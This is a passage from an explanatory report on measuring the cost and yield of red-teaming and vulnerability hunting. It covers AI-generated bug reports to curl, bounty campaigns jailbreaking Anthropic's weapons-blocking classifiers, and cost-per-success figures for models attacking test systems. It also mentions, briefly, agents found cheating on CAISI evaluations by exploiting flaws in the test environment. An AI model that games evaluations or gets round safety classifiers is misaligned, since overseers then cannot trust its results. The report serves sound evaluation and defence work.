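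curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026 and began taking reports through HackerOne again in March. The reports improved sharply. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, although almost every reporter now used AI. If a report still took 1.5 hours, review time per vulnerability had fallen to about ten hours. But the number of reports had grown too. By May the project was getting more than one a day, in a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes, against about two a week in early 2025. At 1.5 hours each, the monthly workload had more than tripled, from about 13 hours to 45. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July.

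Cost per finding would show only the improvement. The total review load matters at least as much to a small team with fixed hours, and anyone running a cheap automated search can impose that load on people who never agreed to it.

Reviewers also have to decide what kind of problem each finding is. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report on curl by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of work curl's security team accepted one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports that the team accepted five, classed 36 as "just bugs", and rejected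 four. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Counting all 41 problems would make the cost per finding about one-eighth of what it would be if only the five vulnerabilities counted.

Even one person can change their mind about whether a finding is a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then deciding that it was just a bug.

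Anthropic's own figures look much better. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update on its effort to find flaws in important software, reports checks on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and 1,587 findings (90.6%) proved real. The figures from curl don't refute that. curl had already fixed two to three hundred bugs after scans by other AI tools, so its base rate was low, and the formula above predicts that a low share of flags in such a project will be real. The scanner had also rated 44 of its 45 curl claims as low severity, while Anthropic's sample contained only claims of serious flaws. Finally, a security firm can establish that a flaw exists, but curl's maintainers also know which behaviour they intended and documented.

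Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the rate for another reason. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. These counts justify asking for more detail, but a company may withdraw a report about a real flaw, and fixes arrive long after reports.

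The definition of a failure can be even looser for a language model. Wei and colleagues describe a case of "data exfiltration" in which the tested model invented realistic personal details. They argue that plausible fakes can still mislead people and help with misuse. A reviewer at the parcel company from earlier would probably reject the finding, since a made-up address doesn't expose any real customer's details. Both positions are reasonable, but they give different counts, so the team has to choose one before the run starts.

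### Review time in automated audits

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, has a judge model that passes the most worrying conversations to a person. No maintainer accepts or rejects Petri's reports. According to Petri's *Scorer*, the judge's scales include "concerning", for concretely dangerous behaviour, and "needs_attention", for anything that deserves a look for any reason. A team that counts "needs_attention" flags will have more to read, and probably a smaller share of them will be real problems.

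Anthropic promises comprehensive audits "with minimal researcher effort". Published measurements of how long it takes to read the conversations are hard to find, but a rough estimate needs only the number of conversations and the minutes spent on each. In a pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, or 1,554 conversations if each pairing ran once. At six minutes each, a person would need 155 hours to read them all, which would cost about $15,500 at $100 an hour. Reading only the highest-scoring 5% would take under eight hours and cost about $780. Six minutes is optimistic for a long conversation with simulated tools.

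The judge cites the passages that led to its scores, so reviewers can go straight to them, which should save time. The citations also make reviewers less independent of the judge. A reviewer who reads only the cited passage may miss an earlier turn in which the auditor model more or less requested the bad behaviour, and would then confirm a failure that is little evidence about the tested model.

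Some flags come from faults in the test itself. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the use of AI tools to examine transcripts for such faults. CAISI has used these tools to find cases in which agents cheated on its evaluations. When an agent exploits a mistake in the test environment, this may reveal something important about its behaviour or only the mistake itself. The reviewer has to work out which, and that takes longer than checking whether a reply contains a forbidden fact.

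### When two findings are the same

Suppose reviewers have now confirmed the 20 findings in the worked example. The number of problems depends on the rule for merging findings. The counts below are illustrative, apart from the eight distinct causes already given.

| Merge findings that share the same... | Distinct findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 20 | $265 |
| Technique | 12 | $442 |
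| Cause | 8 | $663 |
| Fix | 3 | $1,767 |

The **same prompt** rule treats findings as duplicates only if their prompts are identical. Anyone can apply it, but a program can produce any number of "distinct" findings by changing one word at a time.

**Same technique** counts variations on one approach as one finding. For the parcel chatbot, posing as a flatmate and posing as a courier would both be false claims of identity. This removes most of the padding from the count, but techniques and weaknesses don't match one to one. Posing as a flatmate and asking for a translation of the delivery note are different techniques, but both might reveal the same address because the bot never checks who is asking.

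The **same cause** rule counts findings that come from one weakness as a single finding, and this report uses it to define a distinct finding. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether two failures of a language model share a cause, because the model has no faulty line of code to point to, as ordinary software often does.

**Same fix** replaces that argument with an experiment. The developer fixes one finding, reruns the others, and merges any that have stopped working into the first. The result depends heavily on the fix. If the developer banned the word "flatmate", the courier trick would still work and count separately. If the developer stopped the bot from discussing addresses at all, every address finding would merge into one, but customers could no longer use the bot to find out where their parcel went.

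A sensible compromise is to use the fix as evidence about the cause. The developer looks for the narrowest change that stops a finding and its close variations while the system still does its normal job, then checks which other findings it also stops. This takes engineering time, and outside testers often can't do it. They should instead merge findings by technique, state that they did, and expect the developer to count fewer distinct problems.

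Wei and colleagues count "unique validated vulnerabilities" but don't give a rule for uniqueness. They do require their program to vary its prompts. When they removed that requirement, the total fell from 47 to 39 but the number of novel vulnerabilities halved, from 12 to 6, so the total alone would understate the effect.

Duplicates also arise between teams. Stenberg says that curl now gets very detailed duplicates, which he takes as a sign that the reporters used AI. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had already been patched when Anthropic reported them. Adding up each team's distinct findings will therefore overstate what the teams found together. Whether a repeat should count depends on what the count is for. A manager dividing a budget gains nothing from paying for a known problem, but someone tracking the strength of safeguards learns from a repeat that the hole is still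 open.

### Severity and weighted totals

Eight distinct findings could be eight embarrassing replies or eight ways to get help with a weapon. Most teams therefore grade findings. curl uses four levels, low, medium, high and critical, and Stenberg (2026) explains that the project doesn't believe in CVSS, the software industry's standard scoring formula. Wei and colleagues have experts score each vulnerability from 1 to 10 on severity (*S*), breadth (*B*, how easily similar prompts trigger it), novelty (*N*) and reproducibility (*R*). They combine these as

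composite = 0.4*S* + 0.2*B* + 0.2*N* + 0.2*R*

and call a vulnerability "high-severity" if the composite is at least 7. By that test, 21 of their 47 qualified. The label is misleading, because 60% of the weight goes to things other than harm. A well-known failure with the maximum severity of 10, breadth 5, novelty 1 and reproducibility 8 scores 6.8 and misses the cut. A new one with a severity of only 5 and 9 on everything else scores 7.4 and makes it.

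The people who grade severity also have a stake in the grades. Bounty hunters usually earn more for more severe flaws, and LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes Stenberg's complaint that "every report is labeled critical". Of the 73 vulnerabilities in curl's earlier count, only three were rated high and none critical. A system's owners may prefer lower ratings. curl has openly raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports it would once have counted as vulnerabilities are now classed as bugs, and its confirmation rates before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

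Models seem to grade too high as well. Mythos Preview had rated all 1,587 real findings in Anthropic's sample high or critical, but reviewers kept only 1,094 at those levels and downgraded nearly a third. Garrity compared the findings in the ledger that had grades from both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. If a high or critical finding counted for 10 points and any other for 1, the total for these findings would be 64% higher under Claude's grades than under the maintainers'.

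The severity weights can change which tester looks better. Suppose two teams spend the same amount. Team A finds 30 minor problems and 1 critical one, and Team B finds 3 critical ones. Team B scores higher only if a critical problem counts for more than 15 minor ones.

| Weight of a minor finding | Weight of a critical finding | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 300 |

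Team A ranks higher in the top row and Team B in the bottom row. If a critical finding counts as much as *w* minor ones, the teams tie when 30 + *w* = 3*w*, which gives *w* = 15. A reader who gives critical findings more weight than that should prefer Team B.

A good argument against adding severity grades is that words like "minor" and "critical" rank findings without showing how far apart they are, so any weights that keep the order fit the grades equally well. Adding scores from 1 to 10 has the same problem, since nobody has established that a 10 is twice as bad as a 5. Weights are easier to defend when they estimate something that people can add, such as the expected number of people harmed or the expected loss in dollars. These estimates may be badly wrong, but critics can use evidence to dispute them.

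Two teams can sometimes be ranked without choosing severity weights, by counting each team's findings at each grade or worse. A team that is level or ahead on every count, and ahead on at least one, scores higher under any positive weights that rise with severity. Suppose Team A has 31 findings that are minor or worse, 1 of them critical, and Team B has 3 findings, all critical. Each team is ahead on one count, so the ranking depends on the weights. If Team B had also found 28 minor problems, it would be level on the first count and ahead on the second, and would score higher under any such weights.

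Otherwise it is safer to report each grade separately. If one of the eight findings in the worked example is critical and seven are minor, the run cost $5,300 per critical finding and about $757 per minor one. Both figures divide the same $5,300, so they can't be added together, and they don't show that the team could have bought the minor findings alone for less. Separate figures also rest on small counts, so a second critical finding would have halved the cost per critical finding.

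### Six measures for one campaign

Wei and colleagues propose six measures for an automated red-teaming campaign, most of which correspond to a stage between flag and finding.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Discovery rate | Unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time |
| Coverage score | How many of six threat categories produced a failure |
| Severity distribution | The spread of composite scores |
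| False positive rate | Errors found when experts audit a sample |
| Reproducibility rate | How often a vulnerability reappears in independent trials |
| Novelty score | Distance from the starting prompts and public benchmarks |

Their results support publishing several measures. When they stopped requiring the program to cover every category, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories. A high coverage score is easy to get, though, because a single failure marks a category as covered. "False positive rate" needs a definition each time it appears, since some people use it for the share of harmless outputs that a judge flags and others for the share of flags that are wrong. In the worked example, the first is 2.3% and the second is 96%.

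Wei and colleagues separately report a cost of $12.50 per vulnerability, which works out at about $28 for each one they call high-severity. Neither figure includes the cost of the experts' time to validate the findings and score each on four scales. If that work took one hour per vulnerability at $100 an hour, the cost would rise to $112.50 per vulnerability.

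## Turning counts and costs into a rate with an uncertainty

The eight distinct findings in the worked example cost $5,300, or $663 each. If the same team had repeated the run on the same system with fresh prompts, it might have found six problems or eleven, and the cost per finding would have been $883 or $482. The cost per finding is therefore an estimate and needs a range.

### Expected cost per success

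The simplest case is a single task that a tester can attempt again and again, such as breaking into a test server. Irregular estimates the *expected cost per success* of such a task as

total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

The measure follows from a model of independent retries. Suppose each run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier runs. An attacker always makes one run, makes another only if that fails (probability 1 − *p*), makes a third only if both have failed (probability (1 − *p*)²), and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of runs:

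1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + ... = 1 ÷ *p*

The expected cost of a success is therefore *c* ÷ *p*. Irregular gives figures for one advanced model on two hacking tasks. In the cryptography task, the model had to exploit a program that used encryption incorrectly. In the network task, it had to move from one machine to others and exploit a flaw that was already public.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
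|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The task's success rate is only 1.7%, but many criminals could afford $224. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such a task as practically solved, at least where attackers can retry freely and are limited by money.

The average cost of a successful run is a poor substitute for the expected cost per success, because it leaves out the failures that came before. If a successful run costs *s* and a failed one costs *f*, then

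expected cost per success = *s* + [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × *f*

For the network task, Irregular's figures imply that a failed run cost about $41.60. An attacker can expect about 23 failures per success, which cost $959 in total, and the successful run adds $7.15. Failed runs cost more because they continue to the limit, while a successful run ends when the model reaches its goal.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It gave language models 70 challenges in attacking AI systems, with up to 100 steps per run and usually ten runs per challenge. Successful runs averaged 19 conversation turns, while failed runs averaged 186. The table shows four of the twelve models.

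| Model | Successful runs | Average cost, successful run | Average cost, failed run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 118 of 700 | $0.012 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| Llama 4 17B | 7 of 700 | $0.0025 | $0.096 | $9.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 328 of 700 | $0.77 | $11.92 | $14.29 |
| GPT-4.5 | 135 of 366 | $6.06 | $133.35 | $234.24 |

Failed runs made up 95% of the cost for Claude and 97% for GPT-4.5. Leaving them out would also change how the models rank on cost per success. Llama's successful runs were the cheapest, but it failed so often that, with failed runs included, each success cost nearly twelve times as much as one of Gemini's.

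Some of these figures depend on which count is right. Dawson and colleagues report 188 successful runs for DeepSeek R1 in one table and 137 in another. They used the lower count to calculate a cost of $24.90 per success. The higher count would give about $18.

The cost of a failed run also depends on the limit the evaluator sets. If Irregular had stopped every run of the network task at a third of its limit, without losing any successes, and costs had fallen in proportion, the expected cost per success would have dropped from $965 to about $327. Too short a limit would cut off slow successes and could push the cost up again. Irregular suggests basing the limit on what the relevant attackers could spend, which is better than choosing a round number of steps. Models might also do better if they gave up on unpromising approaches sooner, as Dawson and colleagues suggest, and a real attacker would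 have good reason to make them do so.

### Why the average is not a budget

Someone who budgets exactly $224 for the cryptography task has a fair chance of getting no successful run. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives the following budgets at Irregular's average cost per run.

| Chance of at least one success | Cryptography task | Network task |
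|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 runs, $156 | 17 runs, $683 |
| About 63% | 58 runs, $221 | 24 runs, $964 |
| 95% | 175 runs, $667 | 71 runs, $2,853 |

The middle row corresponds roughly to spending the expected cost per success, which leaves more than a one-in-three chance of failure. On the cryptography task, half of all attackers would succeed for $156 or less, but a few would need many more attempts, which raises the average to $224. When *p* is small, a 95% chance of success costs about three times the average. The 95% budget is useful to a defender who wants to know how much money a determined attacker would need, while the 50% budget or lower is more relevant to one who worries about many casual attackers.

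These budgets assume that every run has the same chance of success, which is often false. In Dawson and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 46.9% of its runs but failed all ten runs at 27 of the 70 challenges. If its chance of success had been 46.9% on every challenge, it would have had only a 0.2% probability of failing all ten runs at any given challenge, and would probably have solved all 70. Its average cost of $14.29 per success is a reasonable guide for an attacker who will take any success, but not for one who needs to solve one of those 27.

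The success rate is also uncertain. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its two rates, so a reader can't tell how precise the $965 figure is. It does note that evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred runs. A rate of 4.16% is close to one success in 24 runs. If that was the result, an exact 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000. Ten successes in 240 runs would give almost the same rate but narrow the cost range to about $530 to $2,000.

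### Intervals for rare findings

A campaign that looks for many different problems has no single task to retry, but the arithmetic is similar. Statisticians often use a *Poisson* model for counts of rare events that occur independently and at a constant rate. Its exact 95% interval contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low or lower. If a campaign reports a cost of $1,000 per finding, the range around that figure depends only on the number of findings.

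| Findings | 95% range for a reported cost of $1,000 per finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | $179 to $39,500 |
| 2 | $277 to $8,260 |
| 5 | $429 to $3,080 |
| 10 | $544 to $2,090 |
| 100 | $822 to $1,230 |

The ranges are lopsided because cost per finding is the total cost divided by the count. When the true rate of findings might be close to zero, the true cost per finding might be very large.

The $663 in the worked example has a range of about $336 to $1,530. For the single critical finding, the range is about $950 to $209,000, so the run gives almost no information about the cost of finding the next critical problem. Even these ranges are too narrow as forecasts, because they are calculated with a constant rate, and the actual rate usually falls as testers use up the easy problems.

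### Anthropic's four classifier systems

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four versions of the filters it uses to block help with weapons. It is one of the most detailed public examples of a rate of findings, but there are so few findings that chance can greatly affect the rate.

The *last-generation* system checked inputs and outputs separately. The *exchange classifier* checked each reply together with its prompt. The *two-stage cascade* ran a low-compute filter on all traffic and passed suspicious exchanges to one that used more compute. The *production* system replaced the first filter with a probe, which checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content.

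Bounty hunters attacked each system to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer counted as detailed if it scored at least half as high on a marking scheme as an answer from a model without safeguards.

Anthropic then divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. It counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters, to exclude people using their access for something other than red teaming. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's published counts and don't appear in its paper in this form.

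| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system's observed rate is just over a quarter of the last-generation system's. But all four intervals overlap, and any true rate between 10 and 20 per million would be consistent with every row.

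Two rates can differ convincingly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so a direct test is better. The last-generation and production systems had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system. The probability of a gap at least this large in the production system's favour, with one or none of the 14 turning up there, would then be about 0.15.

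In its public summary, Anthropic reports the production system's rate without an interval and calls it the lowest of any approach the company has tested, which is true of the observed rates. Anthropic also claims that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. By the same test, that difference would have a probability of about 0.25 if the exchange classifier were no better than the system before it.

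There is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the test against the last-generation system gives about 0.045. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known. More testing of the production system would have helped most. If it had also received 695,000 queries, at the same rate testers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the probability would have fallen to between 0.01 and 0.025.

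#### Queries or hours

Participants also reported how long they had spent developing each attack. For the production system, Anthropic estimated a total of 1,736 hours from its usage logs, which it divided into five-minute blocks. The systems rank in a different order by hours than by queries.

The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both had 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries. However, the one attack that got answers to all eight questions from the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop, while high-risk attacks on the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average. The only high-risk attack on the production system took 30 hours. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions from the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours. By hours per attack, the exchange classifier looks the strongest, although the production system has the fewest vulnerabilities per query.

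The comparison isn't quite fair, because an attack that answers all eight questions is harder to build than one that answers six, but correcting for that doesn't restore the order. Anthropic reports that 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time for any system, so somebody must have found the exchange classifier's other high-risk vulnerability in less than 30 hours. The classifier's average for high-risk attacks was therefore between 50 and 65 hours, still well above the production system's 30. The production system does best by *minimum* time, however.

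Anthropic prefers the rate per query because the systems received very different amounts of testing, and it expects its other measures to depend more heavily on that amount. This is a good reason to reject the raw count and the minimum time. Other things being equal, more people attacking a system will find more vulnerabilities, and the fastest of them will find one sooner. Discovery time, like the average cost of a successful run, also leaves out everyone who failed. The one successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, but the whole campaign took 1,736. The estimate is therefore 1,736 hours per high-risk vulnerability, with a 95% range from about 310 to 69,000.

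The rate per query has weaknesses too. A participant who runs a script can add thousands of careless queries, which lower the rate without making the system safer. The 5% rule for excluding participants also depends on the filters under test, since a stricter system will refuse more of the same person's prompts. The best solution would be to publish total hours for all four systems, as Anthropic did for the production system, so readers could calculate both rates.

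#### What else changed

The four campaigns also differed in ways that no uncertainty interval accounts for. The filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the last-generation system, Claude Opus 4 in the next two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. Anthropic argues that the change of model matters little when comparing the last-generation system with the exchange classifier, because its earlier work found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the filters.

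The rules changed between the tests of the exchange classifier and those of the two-stage cascade. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped or motivated testers, making the later systems look weaker than they were. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that answered six. It replaced credits for model use with free access to the guarded model alone, partly to prevent misuse, so the later totals may contain fewer irrelevant queries. Some of these changes would raise the rate and others would lower it, and the published counts aren't enough to separate their effects from those of the filters.

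A footnote in the paper gives a stronger reason to doubt that the rates are properties of the systems. Participants in the bounty programme sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When testers find nothing

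A search that finds nothing has no cost per finding, but it still puts a limit on the failure rate. If each of *n* independent tests has a probability *p* of revealing a failure, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

95% upper bound on *p* = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact version to benchmarks of different sizes. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% (about one in 174) for 520 prompts and 0.14% (one in 701) for 2,100 prompts.

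The same rule gives a lower bound on cost. If the tests cost *C* in total, each one cost *C* ÷ *n*, and dividing that by 3 ÷ *n* gives

95% lower bound on cost per finding = *C* ÷ 3

To interpret a search that found nothing, readers need to know how much was spent on it. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that an evaluator abandoned after $2. The lower bounds on the cost per success are about $3,300 and 67 cents. Irregular also wants evaluators to include what they spent on giving the model tools or human help, since a model that fails without help may succeed with it.

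In Dawson and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B failed all 700 runs at a total cost of $576. The rule of three gives a lower bound of $192 on its cost per success on those challenges, compared with the $0.80 that Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved. This is strong evidence that Llama was the worse attacker in that harness, but it doesn't show that the challenges were hard.

The bound also applies only to the kind of testing that produced it. The 569,000 queries to Anthropic's two-stage cascade imply a rate of universal jailbreaks below about five per million queries for bounty programme participants. That bound may well be correct, but the outside experts still broke the system. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the tests were more likely to expose an unsafe system, and the rule of three doesn't account for that likelihood.

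A team can also invalidate the rule by choosing when to start and stop counting. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time. It has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, which is the error the rule allows. But if the team restarts its count after every failure and stops at the first run of 300 passes, it has a 63% chance of getting such a run within 20 starts. It could then report a failure rate "below 1%" after seeing the system fail many times.

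*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a case in which testers do need to restart their count. They often want to know the probability that the next session will reveal a new type of failure, and that probability falls each time they discover one. The paper's method starts a new statistical test at every step and weights the tests so that the weights add up to no more than one. The resulting upper bound on the probability is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds even if testers look at results as they arrive and stop whenever they like. The paper checks the method with 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 sessions each. These sessions were drawn from a set of 4,961 with known types of failure, so the bound could be compared with the true probability.

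### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas need the number of independent trials, which is usually smaller than the number of prompts in the log. Kaur argues that when an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the replies so far, the whole campaign is one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

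The choice of unit can change how strong a result looks. In Anthropic's first bounty programme for its classifiers, 183 participants found no universal jailbreak. If each participant is one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the chance that a similar participant would succeed. At that limit, another 183 people would be expected to find about three universal jailbreaks. Counting every message as a trial would give a far smaller percentage, which a reader could easily mistake for much stronger evidence.

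The intervals for Anthropic's four systems have the same problem because they treat each vulnerability as an independent event. If one participant found several of the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows, and the evidence for a difference between the systems is even weaker.

Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each family contains *m* prompts on average, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family agree (from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement), then

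effective sample size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Even weak agreement within families matters when the families are large. With *ρ* at 0.1, a benchmark of 520 prompts has an effective size of about 274 if each family contains 10 prompts, and about 153 if each contains 25. If no failures were found, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from about 0.6% to roughly 1.1% with families of 10, or 2% with families of 25. Kaur warns that these are approximations, and recommends publishing the exact interval for the original count alongside one from a model that allows for the clustering.

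Clustering weakens a claim about the cost of a *distinct* finding less. Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten, and the prompts in a family always succeed or fail together. The test then has only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 6%. But each trial now costs as much as ten prompts, which offsets the rise in the bound. Since each family can reveal only one distinct problem, the lower bound on cost per distinct finding is still about a third of the total spending, which is another reason to publish that total.

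Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four that led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. The published count doesn't show how many of the 20 responses to the four flagged prompts were harmful. If no other prompt produced a harmful response, the total was between four and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

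Kaur asks testers to state the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures counted in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation within families. Most of this is already in the testers' logs. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents included the information about correlation needed to interpret such a result.

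## How the yield falls as testing continues

The ranges in the previous section are based on a constant rate of findings, but in most campaigns the rate falls. It falls even when testers don't look for the easy problems first. A failure that occurs on average once in 50 attempts will probably turn up in the first hundred, while one that occurs once in 5,000 probably won't. Later attempts therefore produce more repeats and fewer new failures.

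A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct findings against the total spent so far. Suppose the parcel company pays for a longer test of its chatbot, and the curve passes through these points.

| Spent so far | Distinct findings | Average cost per finding | Cost of each finding since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | $100 | $100 |
| $1,000 | 8 | $125 | $167 |
| $2,000 | 10 | $200 | $500 |
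| $4,000 | 11 | $364 | $2,000 |

The last column estimates the *marginal cost*, the cost of the next distinct finding, by dividing the extra spending by the extra findings. On a graph of findings against spending, a flatter line from the origin to the latest point means a higher average cost, and a flatter curve at that point means a higher marginal cost.

A team that stopped at $500 would report $100 per finding, while one that continued to $4,000 would report $364 for the same tester and chatbot. The second team would look less efficient because it had been more thorough. The average cost per finding is also a poor forecast of what further testing will find. Extrapolating from the average at $2,000, a team would expect another $2,000 to buy ten more findings, but in this campaign it buys one.

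In practice, the curve of total findings rises in steps, and the gap between two findings depends heavily on chance. It is better to measure the resources needed for each additional finding over a stretch of testing that contains several findings, although the estimate will then lag behind the current value.

### Why each further bug costs more

Some of the most detailed discovery curves come from fuzzing, the testing of software with generated inputs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost three hundred open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, using the equivalent of one processor running for over four years. They then calculated what more machines would have achieved by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, as though a single fuzzer had produced inputs that many times faster. Real machines lose time coordinating with each other, so these estimates are optimistic.

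Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, and 512 machines would cut the time to expose the known vulnerabilities in one set of 25 programs from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding more bugs in the same time took many more machines, because each doubling of the machines added only about as many bugs as the doubling before. For the vulnerabilities in those 25 programs, this pattern explained more than 97% of the variation.

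The same rule applies to running one machine for longer, and therefore to spending more money. If each doubling of the budget adds one finding, the next finding costs as much as everything spent so far. After the first $1,000, the next finding costs another $1,000, the one after that $2,000, and the one after that $4,000.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google multiplies its fuzzing machines by 100, finds five new critical bugs, and fixes them. To find five more with the same fuzzer, an attacker would need 100 times as many machines as Google's enlarged fleet. An attacker with twice as many would find about 0.75 bugs on average under their rule. (They put the chance of finding one at about 15% or less, which seems to leave out the fact that the hundredfold increase found five bugs.)

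That helps a defender only if the attacker uses the same method. One of the practitioners they quote objects that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed, since a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding it by orders of magnitude. The expert in Timm and colleagues' jailbreak tests had a similar advantage over random search.

Their explanation starts with the chance, *p*, that a single random input triggers a particular bug. The probability of having found that bug after *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the sum of these probabilities over all bugs is the expected number found. If *p* is 1%, the probability is 63% after 100 inputs and 99% after 500. If *p* is 0.01%, those figures are 1% and 5%. At any point in testing, most bugs are either almost certain or very unlikely to have been found.

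Suppose that a few bugs are common and many are rare, with each bug half as likely to turn up as the one before. If the first takes about 100 inputs to find, the second takes 200, the third 400 and the fourth 800, so testers must double the number of inputs to find each additional bug. The known bugs remain easy to find because they take the same number of inputs however fast the inputs arrive.

The rule depends on that mix of common and rare bugs. It fails if there is only one bug, or if all the bugs are equally likely. The mathematics also covers only fuzzers that choose inputs at random, while the two in the experiments learn from inputs that reach new code. In the experiments, some programs yielded less per doubling than the rule predicts. In another program, the amount of code reached suddenly grew faster partway through the campaign, so a flat stretch of the curve doesn't prove that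 nothing is left to find.

A team testing a chatbot can check whether its results follow the rule by plotting findings against the number of times its spending has doubled. A roughly straight line would support using the rule to forecast the next finding.

### Estimating the chance of something new

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to forecast discoveries in software testing. Ecologists trapping insects in a rainforest catch the common species many times but miss many of the rare ones, so they use statistics to estimate what they missed. Böhme treats each test input as a trapped insect and each type of program behaviour, such as a crash at a particular point, as a species. The central hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample carry information about the species not yet found.

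The *Good-Turing* estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, puts this into a simple formula:

chance that the next test reveals a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts at $2 each and finds 12 types of failure, four of which appeared only once. If the team shuffled the attempts into a random order, the last one would reveal a new type only if it was one of the four attempts that found those types, a probability of 0.4%. The next attempt should have about the same chance of revealing a new type, so the team can expect to spend about $500 to find one. The average so far is $2,000 ÷ 12, or about $167 per type, a third of the expected cost of the next.

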